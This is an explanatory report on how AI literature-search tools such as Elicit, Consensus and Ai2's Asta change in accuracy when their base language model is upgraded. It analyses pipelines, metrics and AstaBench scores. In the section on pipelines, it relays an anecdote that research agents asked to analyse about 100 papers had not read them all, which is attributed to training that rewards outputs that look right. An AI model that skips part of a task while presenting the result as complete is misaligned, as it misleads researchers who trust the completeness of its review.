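# How Literature-Search Tools Change in Accuracy When Their Language Model Is Upgraded

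## How a literature-search tool works and where the language model sits

An AI literature-search tool takes a research question in ordinary language, searches for relevant papers, and returns a ranked list, a table of findings or a written answer with citations. Its users include students, clinicians and people writing systematic reviews, which try to find and weigh every study on a question. These products are new. An OECD essay on how Elicit, one of the earliest, was built begins with OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in June 2020.

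Most of these tools use a *base model* rented from another company, a general system such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 that reads, judges and writes text. The tool's makers build the rest, called the *pipeline*: the index of papers, the search method, the prompts, the software that parses PDFs, the order of the steps and the checks on citations. Every few months a better base model comes out, and the makers replace the old one. Replacing it without changing the pipeline is a *model swap*. The effect of a swap on accuracy helps show how far general progress in AI carries over into scientific work. That effect depends first on which steps the base model performs, and it performs fewer than users might assume from the chat box.

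### One question, step by step

Suppose a psychiatrist types "does lithium help bipolar depression?"

Before a user searches, the tool already holds an **index**, a store of titles, abstracts and some full texts. Elicit's index holds 138 million papers and 545,000 registered clinical trials, according to its *AI search for researchers*. Ordinary software collects and updates these records, so upgrading the language model cannot add a missing trial. Access to full text is more limited. The librarian Tay (2025) points out in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that Consensus has full text only for open-access articles and a small share from publishers, and works from titles and abstracts for most of the rest. If a lithium trial is behind a paywall and its abstract leaves out the dose, a more capable base model still cannot report the dose.

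The base model is often used first to write search queries. Systematic reviewers have long listed every variant of each search term by hand, and Elicit's *From grep to SPLADE* explains how a language model can be prompted to do the same, with terms such as "lithium carbonate", "bipolar II" and "depressive episode". Tay describes a run of Consensus's Deep mode in which one question became 20 queries with 1,004 hits, and a search through citations added 43 more. Changing the model can change those queries, and therefore which papers turn up, even when the search engine stays the same.

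The **search** itself usually runs without the base model. A program called the *retriever* scores documents against the query by shared words, by meaning, or by both. BM25, the standard keyword formula, counts the query's words in each document and gives rare words more weight. It uses no language model, and a search for "lithium" will miss a paper whose abstract mentions only mood stabilisers. To compare meaning, an *embedding model* turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. In an example from Keenious, another scholarly search tool, a query on teenage mental health and social media finds papers on adolescent well-being and smartphone use. But a paper on lithium for mania is also close to our question, even though it answers a different one.

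The embedding model and the base model are both neural networks trained on language, but an embedding model turns text into numbers, while a base model responds to text with more text. Makers choose and replace the two separately. Elicit ranks papers with custom embedding models, whichever outside model it uses for the writing. Consensus at one point searched with ELSER, a retrieval model trained by the search-software company Elastic. (ELSER adds related terms to a text and weights them, so that a search engine can match on meaning while still working with words.) Either company can move from one GPT or Claude model to the next without changing its stored vectors. Changing the embedding model is more work, because vectors from two different models are not comparable and the makers have to encode the whole index again.

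A tool that searches by both keyword and embedding must merge two ranked lists. One way to do this without a model is reciprocal rank fusion, which Elastic builds into its search engine. Each paper gets 1/(k + rank) from each list, with k commonly set to 60, and the software adds the two numbers. A lithium trial that comes 3rd by keyword and 10th by embedding scores 1/63 + 1/70, about 0.030. A trial that comes first in one list and doesn't appear in the other scores 1/61, about 0.016, and so ranks lower.

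The next step is **reranking**, in which a slower and more careful model reorders the top of the merged list (Elastic's *What is semantic reranking and how to use it?* introduces the technique). Elicit says on its product page that large language models re-prioritise the top 1,000 papers, but on its support site it describes a relevance classifier trained for the purpose and says it keeps the top 500. The two accounts may belong to different versions of the product. A model swap would change the ranking if a rented model does the reranking, but not if a purpose-trained classifier does. According to Tay, Consensus adds metadata at this point: citation counts, recency and the reputation of the journal. In the run he describes, the tool cut 1,047 hits to 714 by dropping duplicates and papers without abstracts, then to 573 by removing papers of low relevance, and finally to 50, the only papers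 that reach the model that writes the answer.

**Screening** means deciding, paper by paper, whether a study meets the review's criteria, such as whether it is a randomised trial, whether the patients were in a depressive or a manic episode, and whether the comparison was with placebo. A language model makes these decisions, so replacing it can change any of them. Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews* can screen up to 40,000 papers, giving a score on each criterion and supporting quotations. Reading that many abstracts with a large model costs money, so some tools limit how many it reads. Undermind, a competitor of Elicit and Consensus, has the model read the papers most likely to be relevant first, and uses the falling share of relevant papers to estimate when it has found nearly all of them.

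**Data extraction** copies facts such as sample size, dose and change in depression score from each paper into a table. A parser first gets the text and tables out of the PDF, and then the base model picks out the facts. If the parser scrambles the columns, the model may copy the placebo group's figure under "lithium". Extraction can also affect search. Consensus uses a language model to label each paper's study design and takes the design into account in its ranking, so a model that mistakes a cohort study for a randomised trial can move it up the list. If Consensus stores these labels when it indexes a paper, the old model's mistakes will remain after an upgrade until someone runs the labelling again.

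In the last step, the **cited answer**, the base model receives the selected papers or passages and writes prose with a reference after each claim. Consensus gives the model at most 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode, and Elicit's reports draw on up to 200. Tay notes that ordinary software can check each citation against the index, which makes invented references easy to catch. This check does not detect when the model has misread a real paper.

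The order of steps is less fixed in newer "agentic" designs. The base model also controls whether to search again, follow a citation, or stop, which the pipeline alone controlled in older designs. Changing the model can therefore change how many searches the tool runs and how long it keeps looking.

### What counts as accurate

Say the search returned 1,000 abstracts on lithium, and 50 of them belong in the review. A screener keeps 140.

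| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Rejected | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of relevant papers that the screener kept, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Medical studies call it sensitivity. *Specificity* is the share of irrelevant papers that it correctly rejected, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of the kept papers that are relevant, here 45 of 140, or 32%. So a tool can score 90% on both recall and specificity while about two-thirds of the papers it gives the psychiatrist are irrelevant. This happens because irrelevant abstracts outnumber relevant ones by 19 to 1.

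Recall depends on what one counts as the full set. If 60 relevant papers exist, the search finds 50 of them, and the screener keeps 45 of those, then the search has a recall of 83% and the tool as a whole has a recall of 75%. A perfect screener would raise the tool's recall to 83% at most. The tool's overall recall matters most to systematic reviewers, because they can discard an irrelevant paper in a minute but have no way of noticing a relevant one that never appeared.

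For a table of extracted data, accuracy is the share of entries that are right. Written answers need another measure, *claim support*, which is the share of cited sentences that are backed by the sources they cite. If 17 of the 20 cited sentences in the lithium answer are backed by their sources, claim support is 85%. The sentence "lithium lowers the risk of suicide" may be true but unsupported if it cites a paper about thyroid function. Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* compared models on extraction and reported accuracy and support separately, along with a combined measure that also included whether the answer was direct.

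### The products and their models

Elicit began as a general research assistant, and much of its product is now designed for systematic reviews. In late November 2025, three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Elicit told users that its Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans were running on the new model and that everyone else would have to wait because capacity was short. In May 2026, Elicit announced new screening and extraction models without naming the base models behind them, so it is unclear which model subscribers get today.

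Consensus searches more than 220 million papers and is known for a meter that sorts studies into "yes", "no", "mixed" and "possibly". Its Scholar Agent runs on GPT-5 and divides the work among four agents that plan, search, read and analyse, according to OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025), a customer story that serves as marketing for both firms. In late 2025, Tay found GPT-5 in the Pro and Deep modes, but Consensus may well have changed models since.

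Asta, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the easiest of these systems to study because Ai2 publishes code for its agents. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents belonging to 22 classes. A class is a way of working, and an agent is a class run with a particular language model. Some classes are specialised, such as Asta Scholar QA, which writes literature reports. Others are simple *ReAct agents*, in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a search tool and reads the result. Asta therefore has no single language model, which makes it useful for studying how accuracy changes when the model is upgraded.

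AstaBench is a set of tests. Ai2 groups five of them under literature understanding, and these match the steps above fairly well. PaperFindingBench tests whether an agent can find the papers that fit a description. LitQA2-FullText-Search measures how well the agent ranks papers likely to contain an answer, and LitQA2-FullText scores the answers themselves. ScholarQA-CS2 grades long computer science reports with citations. In ArxivDIGESTables-Clean, the agent builds a comparison table from papers it already has, so the task doesn't test search.

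Perplexity is a general answer engine that searches the web and writes short answers with citations, and its paying users can choose among models from several companies. SciSpace combines paper search with chat about individual PDFs and tables of extracted findings. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, offers agents that search and summarise scientific literature. It also wrote the LitQA2 questions reused in AstaBench. Its PaperQA software is open source and runs on whichever model the user configures. A score for any of these three means little unless it is reported with the model's name and the test date.

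Even a name and a date can mislead, because one product may run several models at once. The publisher Elsevier says in its *AI use FAQ* that it picks a language model for each use case from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Elicit tests candidate models separately for extraction and for report writing, so it may choose a different model for each. During the Opus 4.5 rollout, a free user and a paying user who asked Elicit the same question in the same week could get answers from different models. Some model changes are also unannounced.

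### A new model, a new pipeline or a new test

When a company reports that its tool is more accurate than it was last year, the base model, the pipeline or the test may have changed. A pipeline change might be a larger index or a better parser. A new test can raise the score even if the tool hasn't changed.

Companies tend to change the language model and other parts of a search tool at the same time. Consensus introduced GPT-5 as part of a new four-agent workflow and moved to a different OpenAI programming interface for it, so a comparison of Consensus before and after would attribute the workflow's effects to the model. Elicit's May 2026 release added keyword searches of PubMed and other databases to Elicit's own semantic search, and introduced new screening and extraction models. Elicit also changed its test. In 2025 it compared its screening recommendations with published systematic reviews,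 while in 2026 it used 994 reviews from Cochrane, the medical review network. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 scores therefore combines the effects of the new searches, the new models and the new test. The dated entries on the Elicit blog help a little in separating these changes. They cover research agents on 9 December 2025, the Opus 4.5 evaluation on 17 December, the review release on 6 May 2026, and a stronger research agent with more data sources on 30 June.

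Comparisons between rival products have the same problem. Bragg and colleagues argue that without shared search tools, nobody can tell whether a winning agent has better AI or access to a better source. They gave agents a standard set of tools for searching one corpus, and hid papers published after a cut-off date so that every test searched the same papers. An experimenter can then replace the language model without changing anything else.

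## Three views of where the improvement comes from

People who build and test these tools have given three different answers about what replacing the language model does. The *model view* is that accuracy rises mainly because base models get better, and that a good pipeline interferes with them as little as possible. The *pipeline view* is that accuracy rises mainly because engineers improve the index, the search, the order of steps and the checks. The *interaction view* is that neither contributes a fixed share of the improvement, because the same new model can raise accuracy a lot in one pipeline and have no effect, or even lower it, in another. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Elicit and Ai2 have both given arguments for more than one, sometimes in the same document.

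### Newer models drive the gains

The general argument for the model view predates these products. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He writes that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

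A literature-search pipeline contains a lot of this kind of knowledge. For example, a workflow might copy the way reviewers think they work by making the model check the patient population, then the study design, then the comparison group. If Sutton is right, some later model will do better when given only the question and the criteria. Jungwon Byun, who founded Elicit with Andreas Stuhlmüller, says in *Radically Better Reasoning*, their 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that an overly deterministic system would "run into the bitter lesson issue". Elicit ran a fixed sequence of searching, summarising, screening, extracting and writing until the spring of 2025, when it began rebuilding its product around more flexible agents.

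I would not extend Sutton's argument to these tools' indexes, though. His examples concern how a program should arrive at an answer, whereas an index determines which papers the program can use. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and a company deciding what to release this quarter may care about little beyond the short term.

When Elicit emailed customers that every user would now get its "high accuracy" data extraction, it credited its models, writing that the improvement was possible because "we always use, test, and optimize the best models available". But it also gave a more specific explanation in that email. It had limited this kind of extraction on its cheaper plans because of cost, and in the preceding weeks it had improved its infrastructure and cut the cost sharply. Elicit's quick adoption of Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence of how much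 it values a new model, since its evaluations team first compared the model with three rivals. However, Elicit announced faster reports and a new prose style along with the new model.

Consensus gives a similar account of GPT-5. Christian Salem, a co-founder, says, "The models keep getting better, the system grows with them." According to OpenAI, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Consensus's early tests of how accurately a model calls tools and how stably it plans. That let the team spend less time on elaborate prompts.

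Ai2's contribution is more surprising, because Ai2 builds specialised agents itself. Bragg and colleagues found that most of their specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while the simple ReAct agent did much better. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style loops. If so, and if the trend continues, "there may be diminishing value in application-specific workflows". This is a guess that they did not test. Even if it is right, the ReAct agent in these tests searched the literature with tools that Ai2 had built, so the custom order of steps might lose value, but the search engine would matter as much as before.

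Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Elicit's founders, describes how this loss of value might happen. Developers write software to compensate for a model's weaknesses, the model companies learn from it and train accordingly, and the next model no longer needs the software. Stuhlmüller replied that such things are hard to predict, but noted that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature similar to Elicit's.

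### The pipeline drives the gains

Stuhlmüller's best argument on the other side is that much of literature review can't be checked from the output alone, because the output doesn't show which papers the tool missed. A user who asks for a computer program can run it to see whether it works. But if the user asks whether any paper refutes a certain claim and the tool answers no, the only evidence for that answer is that the tool followed a search strategy that would have found such a paper if one existed.

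He also told The Cognitive Revolution about an informal test in which Elicit's staff asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many papers they had analysed, the agents replied that they had not done all 100. Stuhlmüller blames training that rewards outputs for looking right, with little regard for how the model produced them. This is an anecdote from a competitor, and he gave no model versions or counts, but a pipeline can still prevent the kind of failure he describes. In Elicit, the agent writes a short program in a special-purpose language, with instructions such as "screen all these papers, then extract data", and ordinary software ensures that each step runs on every paper. Byun says the tool will treat document 9,999 the same way as document 5.

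This guarantee covers only whether the model read each paper, not whether it understood it. If the model confuses manic episodes with depressive ones, the software will repeat that mistake across all 10,000 documents.

Elicit makes the same case to customers using PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews. In its May 2026 announcement, Elicit argues that Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini are unusable for such reviews because they lack "reproducible search, documented exclusion, and traceable extraction". By this argument, a better model would not help, because PRISMA is "a property of the process that produced it". I think the argument is right about auditing but weaker about accuracy, because a reproducible keyword search can miss the same trial every time. Elicit acknowledges a similar point when it recommends adding semantic search, which it calls less reproducible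 but potentially more comprehensive.

"By dividing the workflow across agents, we reduce error," Salem says in OpenAI's customer story about Consensus. The story includes no comparison of error rates with and without this division. He also credits assembling the evidence before the model starts to write, which Consensus calls context engineering. The tool gives no answer if no study meets its quality threshold.

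In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 265*, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, says that a system designed to always search first gives "qualitatively very different answers" from a model that relies on its training. That is a good reason to include retrieval, but it is weaker evidence about whether improving retrieval further helps more than upgrading the model, which is the choice most tools now face.

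A 2026 test by Elicit comes closer to that choice. It compared an updated version of Elicit's search engine with the previous version on 399 real searches. For each search, GPT-5.5 judged six pairs of papers without knowing which version had returned which paper. Each pair had one paper from each version's top ten results. The new engine scored 54.1% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 56.4%), where 50% would mean no preference. So search engineering produced a gain without any contribution from the language model that writes the answers, though the gain was fairly small by this measure. Elicit ran the test itself and wrote the judging instructions.

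The most direct comparison in favour of the pipeline view comes from Ai2, whose combined research agent, Asta v0, sends each problem to one of five specialised helpers. Bragg and colleagues reported in August 2025 that these helpers used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. All are older than GPT-5, yet Asta v0 scored about nine points higher overall than a ReAct agent running on GPT-5. Bragg's team credits "the power that comes from designing a special-purpose agent", and adds that the engineering cost much more. The comparison is weaker evidence for this report because the overall score includes coding and data analysis as well as literature work, and because Asta v0 used custom tools while the ReAct agent had only the standard set.

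Commercial interest is a reason to discount some of this testimony. Elicit and Consensus pay to use models that their customers could use directly, often for less money, so both companies need the pipeline to be worth paying for. OpenAI has the opposite interest, and it published Consensus's praise of GPT-5. Ai2 is a non-profit, but it designed the benchmark on which its own agents ranked first.

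### There is no fixed share

Both views so far assume that an improvement can in principle be split into a part due to the model and a part due to the pipeline. A test by Braintrust (2026), which sells software for evaluating AI systems, gives a reason to doubt this. Braintrust gave four models the same general questions, first without web search and then with search from You.com.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
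|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% |

Search added 76 points for GLM-5.2 and 34 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect of changing the model also depended on search. Replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra added 48 points without search but fewer than 6 with it. Search can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Sonnet 5 was well ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash without search and slightly behind with it.

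These were not literature questions, and the models come from different companies, so none of the comparisons is an upgrade in the usual sense. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because a model that already gets half the questions right cannot gain 76 points. But literature tools have a maximum accuracy too, and the closer a tool is to it, the less any single improvement can add.

GPT-5's results in AstaBench are harder to explain away, because the new model lowered some scores. On coding tasks, it helped the ReAct agent but hurt Smolagents Coder, a general agent that Ai2 had customised more heavily, and Bragg and colleagues call its effect there "highly unpredictable". They found the same split in literature work, where Asta Scholar QA got worse with GPT-5. They conclude that switching to the latest model "isn't necessarily a reliable recipe for success". If the same swap raises accuracy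 in one pipeline and lowers it in another, no percentage can describe the model's contribution in general.

This might happen because engineers adjust prompts and limits to suit their current model, and a new one behaves differently. For example, Bragg and colleagues found that weak models such as Gemini Flash cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but often took extra steps or got stuck in loops. A ReAct agent running on them cost twice as much overall and was less accurate.

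Elicit's practice fits the interaction view better than some of its marketing does. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that he keeps being shocked by how similar the leading models have become, but that they are still "micro jagged", meaning that one is better at one step and another at the next. In Elicit's test of Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, Opus extracted data more accurately, while Gemini 3 Pro more often backed its claims with evidence. This is why Elicit assigns models to tasks itself instead of letting users choose. Stuhlmüller said that dropping the next model into Elicit's internal system for automating software work "might be good enough or might not". He worried that reliability in the worst cases improves more slowly than average performance, a worry shared by systematic reviewers who must not miss an important trial.

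The interaction view fits almost any result, so it is informative only if it specifies what the effect depends on. Ai2's guess about GPT-5 is specific enough, since it implies that a specialised agent should regain its lost accuracy if its developers rewrite it as a ReAct-style loop. If a few weeks of prompt adjustments were enough to regain that accuracy, the interaction would be a temporary effect of upgrading, and the model view would need only a small correction.

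### Why the answer matters for AI policy

Some people want helpful uses of AI to advance faster than dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* sets out the idea. Some capabilities pose major risks, such as the ability to explain how to make a biological weapon. Others benefit society generally, like cancer screening, or help to deal with the risks themselves. A tool that finds and weighs scientific evidence looks like a good candidate for faster development, provided that one can improve it without first building a more capable general model. This is possible on the pipeline view, but on the model view, the same advance that makes a tool better at reading clinical trials also makes AI better at everything else.

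Elicit grew out of this line of thought. Byun co-founded Ought, a non-profit research lab, in 2019. According to 80,000 Hours' *Jungwon Byun*, Elicit later left Ought to become a public benefit corporation. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) begins by observing that AI learns fastest where feedback is quick, as it is in keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations and designing toxic molecules. Long-range forecasting, policy and research on AI safety lack quick feedback because the outcome arrives decades later or never. Ought proposed breaking such work into short steps that people can judge one at a time, and supervising those steps. Its worked example was a literature review on iron supplements, with steps to search for studies, check whether each study's population and design fit, discard those with too much bias, and summarise the rest.

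Ought assumed that models would become more capable, and did not claim that tools would improve without them. It wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it wanted to "channel this growth toward good reasoning". James Brady of Elicit hoped that the product would be an "existence proof" that others would copy out of self-interest. But Ought conceded that the history of machine learning was "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", as systems trained end to end replaced structured ones in vision and language.

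Since then, Elicit has moved some way towards what Ought argued against. Stuhlmüller now describes the leading models as trained on outcomes, and Elicit's workflow as a patch one level above them. Elicit still fine-tunes models, but mainly to make them efficient at scale. It has kept the structured workflow, but most of the reading and judging within it depends on models that other companies trained for general use.

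Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* makes the case for acting anyway. It argues that broad AI progress will drive many applications but leaves some freedom over when each one arrives, and that curated data and scaffolding (roughly, the software around a model) can bring one forward. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* goes further, arguing that investment in development has become a bigger bottleneck than model strength for tools that improve reasoning. The main objection is that the next model may make the work useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* raises this objection and recommends aiming for near-term gains, or building high-quality datasets rather than scaffolding that suits one particular model.

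The interaction view has mixed implications. Braintrust's numbers suggest that good retrieval can make a weaker model nearly as useful as a stronger one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants the tool without the more capable model. But if every upgrade can disrupt the pipeline, someone has to keep paying to repair it.

Even a tool improved entirely through its pipeline could speed up work on general AI, because AI researchers read papers too. A commenter on Ought's forum post asked whether Elicit might speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to matter for capabilities, it would be just as useful for safety, and that it would concentrate on supporting safety researchers, which it was "not doing very well" at the time. The two effects could still differ in size.

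### Five questions that divide the views

1. Can anyone define the model's share of a gain? They can if a given model swap adds about the same accuracy in every pipeline. If the amount varies widely, or changes sign, the interaction view is right, and a share describes only the particular tool and upgrade that someone measured.

2. What limits search? If poor queries and poor judgements of relevance cause most of the misses, a newer model should recover many of them. If the index or the retriever is to blame, only engineering will.

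3. Do screening and data extraction still gain from newer models? These tasks consist mostly of reading, so the model view ought to do best here. But Elicit already claims 96% accuracy in extracting methods, participants and interventions. If that figure is right, even a much better model has little left to add on those fields.

4. What makes citations reliable? The leading answer tools in AstaBench owed their advantage to their citation scores, which favours the pipeline view. On the other side, Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* relays a test for *Nature* in which GPT-5 with web access scored 55% on computer-science questions, against 57% for OpenScholar, a purpose-built system from Ai2. GPT-5 did worse without web access.

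5. Can a tool's makers trust an upgrade to help? On the model view they can usually install the new model and expect better results. On the interaction view they have to test each model in each step before they release it, as Elicit did with Claude Opus 4.5.

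## Dividing a gain between the model and the pipeline

If a new model adds about the same accuracy in every pipeline, its share of an improvement is a meaningful number. An experimenter can check this for a particular upgrade with four scores, by testing the old and new base models in both a simple and a specialised pipeline on the same test.

| | Simple pipeline | Specialised pipeline |
|---|---|---|
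| Old model | A | C |
| New model | B | D |

Changing both takes the score from A to D. A company that changes the model first gains B − A from the swap and then D − B from the pipeline. A company that changes the pipeline first gains C − A from the pipeline and then D − C from the swap. Both end up at D, but they can credit the model with very different amounts. The gap between those amounts is the *interaction*:

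interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

Suppose A, B, C and D are 40, 50, 60 and 70. The swap adds 10 points in either pipeline, so the interaction is zero and the model clearly accounts for a third of the 30-point gain. Now suppose D is only 60. The swap still adds 10 points in the simple pipeline but nothing in the specialised one, so the interaction is −10. A negative interaction means that the model and the pipeline partly fix the same problems. A positive one means that each helps more when the other is there.

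If the interaction isn't zero, dividing the gain takes a convention. The usual one comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. With two members there are only two orders:

model's Shapley share = ½ [(B − A) + (D − C)]

pipeline's Shapley share = ½ [(C − A) + (D − B)]

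The two shares always add up to D − A, and the formula gives each side half of the interaction. That treats both orders equally, but nothing about the tool makes half the right amount. A model's share could be 40% because it adds 40% of the gain in either order, or because it adds 80% in one order and nothing in the other, so readers need both of those numbers as well as the share.

### What AstaBench holds constant

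AstaBench allows this calculation because Ai2 ran many of the same models in both simple and specialised agents. The cut-off date for papers was 17 October 2024 for the LitQA2 biology questions, 1 May 2025 for the ScholarQA-CS2 reports and 1 June 2025 for PaperFindingBench. Bragg and colleagues also recorded each run's cost, using a fixed price list so that later price cuts would not affect the comparison.

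The ReAct agent is about as simple as a pipeline can be. The developers of a general testing library wrote its prompt without knowing about AstaBench. The agent shortens long search results and stops after 100 steps, though most models finish in under 12. Bragg and colleagues note in their launch post that general agents such as ReAct always ran at medium reasoning effort, while the specialised agents ran at various levels.

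Ai2 publishes the scores with 95% intervals but does not divide the gains between the model and the pipeline. The divisions below and the intervals on differences were calculated for this report from Ai2's figures. These intervals treat the runs as independent, but all the agents were given the same questions, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

### Cited answers

ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 computer science questions that people typed into the public demo of OpenScholar, such as "How is diversity typically evaluated in recommendation systems?" The agent writes a report with citations, and a language model judges whether each claim is fully supported by its citations, whether each citation at least partly supports its claim, whether each paragraph addresses the question, and how many of the necessary points the report covers. The score is the average of these four measures.

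Asta Scholar QA, the specialised agent, retrieves passages from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine, reranks them, and then uses the model to write the report in several steps. The scores below are for Asta Scholar QA and ReAct, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, as the old model and GPT-5 as the new one.

| | ReAct | Asta Scholar QA | Gain from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
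| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8 ± 8.0 | 87.7 ± 1.4 | +34.9 |
| GPT-5 | 79.8 ± 3.5 | 85.9 ± 1.6 | +6.1 |
| Gain from the model | +27.0 | −1.8 | |

Changing both the model and the pipeline raises the score by 33.1 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 27.0 of those points, or 82%. If it changes second, it accounts for −1.8. The model's Shapley share, which is the average of the two, is 12.6 points, or 38%. The interaction is −28.8 (± 9.0), nearly as large as the whole gain. No actual upgrade in this table adds close to 12.6 points. A company with a simple agent would gain about twice that from GPT-5, while a company with Scholar QA would gain nothing and pay $1.10 per answer instead of $0.13.

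A likely reason for the large interaction is that Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to produce a usable report in ReAct. Ai2 calculates its intervals from the spread of scores across questions, so Gemini's interval of ± 8.0 on 100 questions implies a standard deviation of about 41 points. That is close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 100 with this average, and the scores of consistently mediocre reports would vary too little to produce it. If about 62% of the reports scored 85 and the rest scored zero, the average and spread would almost exactly match Gemini's results. GPT-5-mini scored 26.7 ± 7.4 in ReAct, which would fit a third of its reports scoring 80 and the rest zero. Yet it answered 75% of LitQA2's multiple-choice questions correctly in the same agent.

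Other mixtures would also fit, and confirming this one would require checking Ai2's published logs. But a whole report can fail in obvious ways. ScholarQA-CS2 requires a strict machine-readable format with quotations attached to every citation, and weak models running in ReAct tend to get stuck in loops. If this explanation is right, most of the 27 points came from GPT-5 finishing reports more often, not from reading papers better. Scholar QA's fixed steps also get the report finished, so a better model has little left to fix.

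With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Scholar QA scored between 85.9 and 87.7, while ReAct scored between 52.8 and 79.8. The choice of model still affects Scholar QA, though, since its score fell to 78.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

The drop of 1.8 points when GPT-5 replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash in Scholar QA deserves little weight. Its interval is ± 2.1, so it may be noise. Bragg and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so it graded its own reports as well as GPT-5's. They checked it against Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a correlation of 0.995, but that check would miss a bias shared by both Gemini models. The list of necessary points is another possible source of bias, because Ai2 compiled it from the answers of ten systems before GPT-5 came out. The team tried leaving each of five systems out of the compilation, and three of them, including Scholar QA with tables, lost an average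 of 2.5 points on coverage. Coverage is a quarter of the total score, so the effect on the total is about 0.6 points, which is negligible compared with the interaction of 28.8 but is a third of the 1.8-point drop.

The models in the two columns may also differ slightly. Ai2 used date-stamped versions of both models in ReAct, but its Scholar QA results are marked as using models called by name only, which leaves the choice of version to the provider.

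A broader worry is that the judge may not measure what researchers care about. Bragg's team had experts rank reports from six systems. The experts' ranking agreed moderately with the judge's (Kendall's τ of 0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), with the same order for 11 of the 15 possible pairs. Without Elicit, whose reports the experts consistently ranked lower than the judge did, τ rises to 0.8. So the judge can probably distinguish a failed report from a good one, and the 27-point difference is reliable, but differences of two or three points between good systems are not.

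The scoring of citations also complicates comparisons with commercial tools. A claim that the judge accepts counts in full if the tool supplies a supporting quotation, but only half if it doesn't. Two of the four measures concern citations, so a tool that supplies no quotations cannot score above 75. Ai2 graded Perplexity's deep research system as citing only titles and links, so its 67.3 is out of a possible 75. Some of the gap between it and Scholar QA therefore comes from Scholar QA's quotations, which are useful to anyone who wants to check a claim, rather than from more accurate citations. The judge also doesn't verify that a quotation appears in the paper.

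Smolagents Coder, the general agent in which the model calls its search tools by writing Python code, is a better example of an upgrade lowering a score. On ScholarQA-CS2, replacing GPT-4.1 with its successor, OpenAI's GPT-5, lowered Smolagents Coder's score from 73.7 to 68.4 but raised ReAct's from 70.1 to 79.8. ReAct's gain of 9.7 ± 4.7 points is well outside the margin of error. Smolagents Coder's loss of 5.3 ± 4.9 points is only just outside it, and a few differences like that will appear by chance among this many scores. The difference between the two effects, 15.0 ± 6.8 points, is harder to attribute to chance.

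### Comparison tables

The results look quite different when the agent has to build a table. In ArxivDIGESTables-Clean, it gets a set of papers and a caption, and must choose the columns and fill in the cells. GPT-4o then turns the agent's table into a list of statements and judges how many of the facts in the published table follow from them. Asta Table Synthesis, the specialised agent, first prompts the model to suggest columns from the titles and abstracts. It then turns each column into a question and prompts the model with that question for each paper, along with relevant passages from the full text.

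| | ReAct | Asta Table Synthesis | Gain from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7 ± 2.6 | 31.1 ± 3.6 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 29.4 ± 3.7 | 42.6 ± 3.5 | +13.2 |
| Gain from the model | +7.7 | +11.5 | |

The total gain is 20.9 points, and the model's Shapley share is 9.6 points, or 46%. The interaction is +3.8 ± 6.8 points, so the scores are compatible with no interaction. The share is informative here because the model adds between 37% and 55% of the gain whichever change comes first.

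Ai2 ran eight models in both agents, so this result need not depend on a single pair. The pipeline added between 8.7 and 13.2 points for seven of them, and 16.9 for the weakest, Llama 4 Scout. These gains are fairly constant, given each score's margin of error of about three points. Perhaps the gains from a better model and from the pipeline add together because neither agent scores anywhere near the maximum. The two may also improve different things, since asking about each column separately helps a strong model as well as a weak one.

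### The share depends on the old model

Both calculations so far start from a weak model. Ai2's figures also allow a start from a strong one.

| Test and swap | Model changed first | Model changed second | Interaction | Model's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
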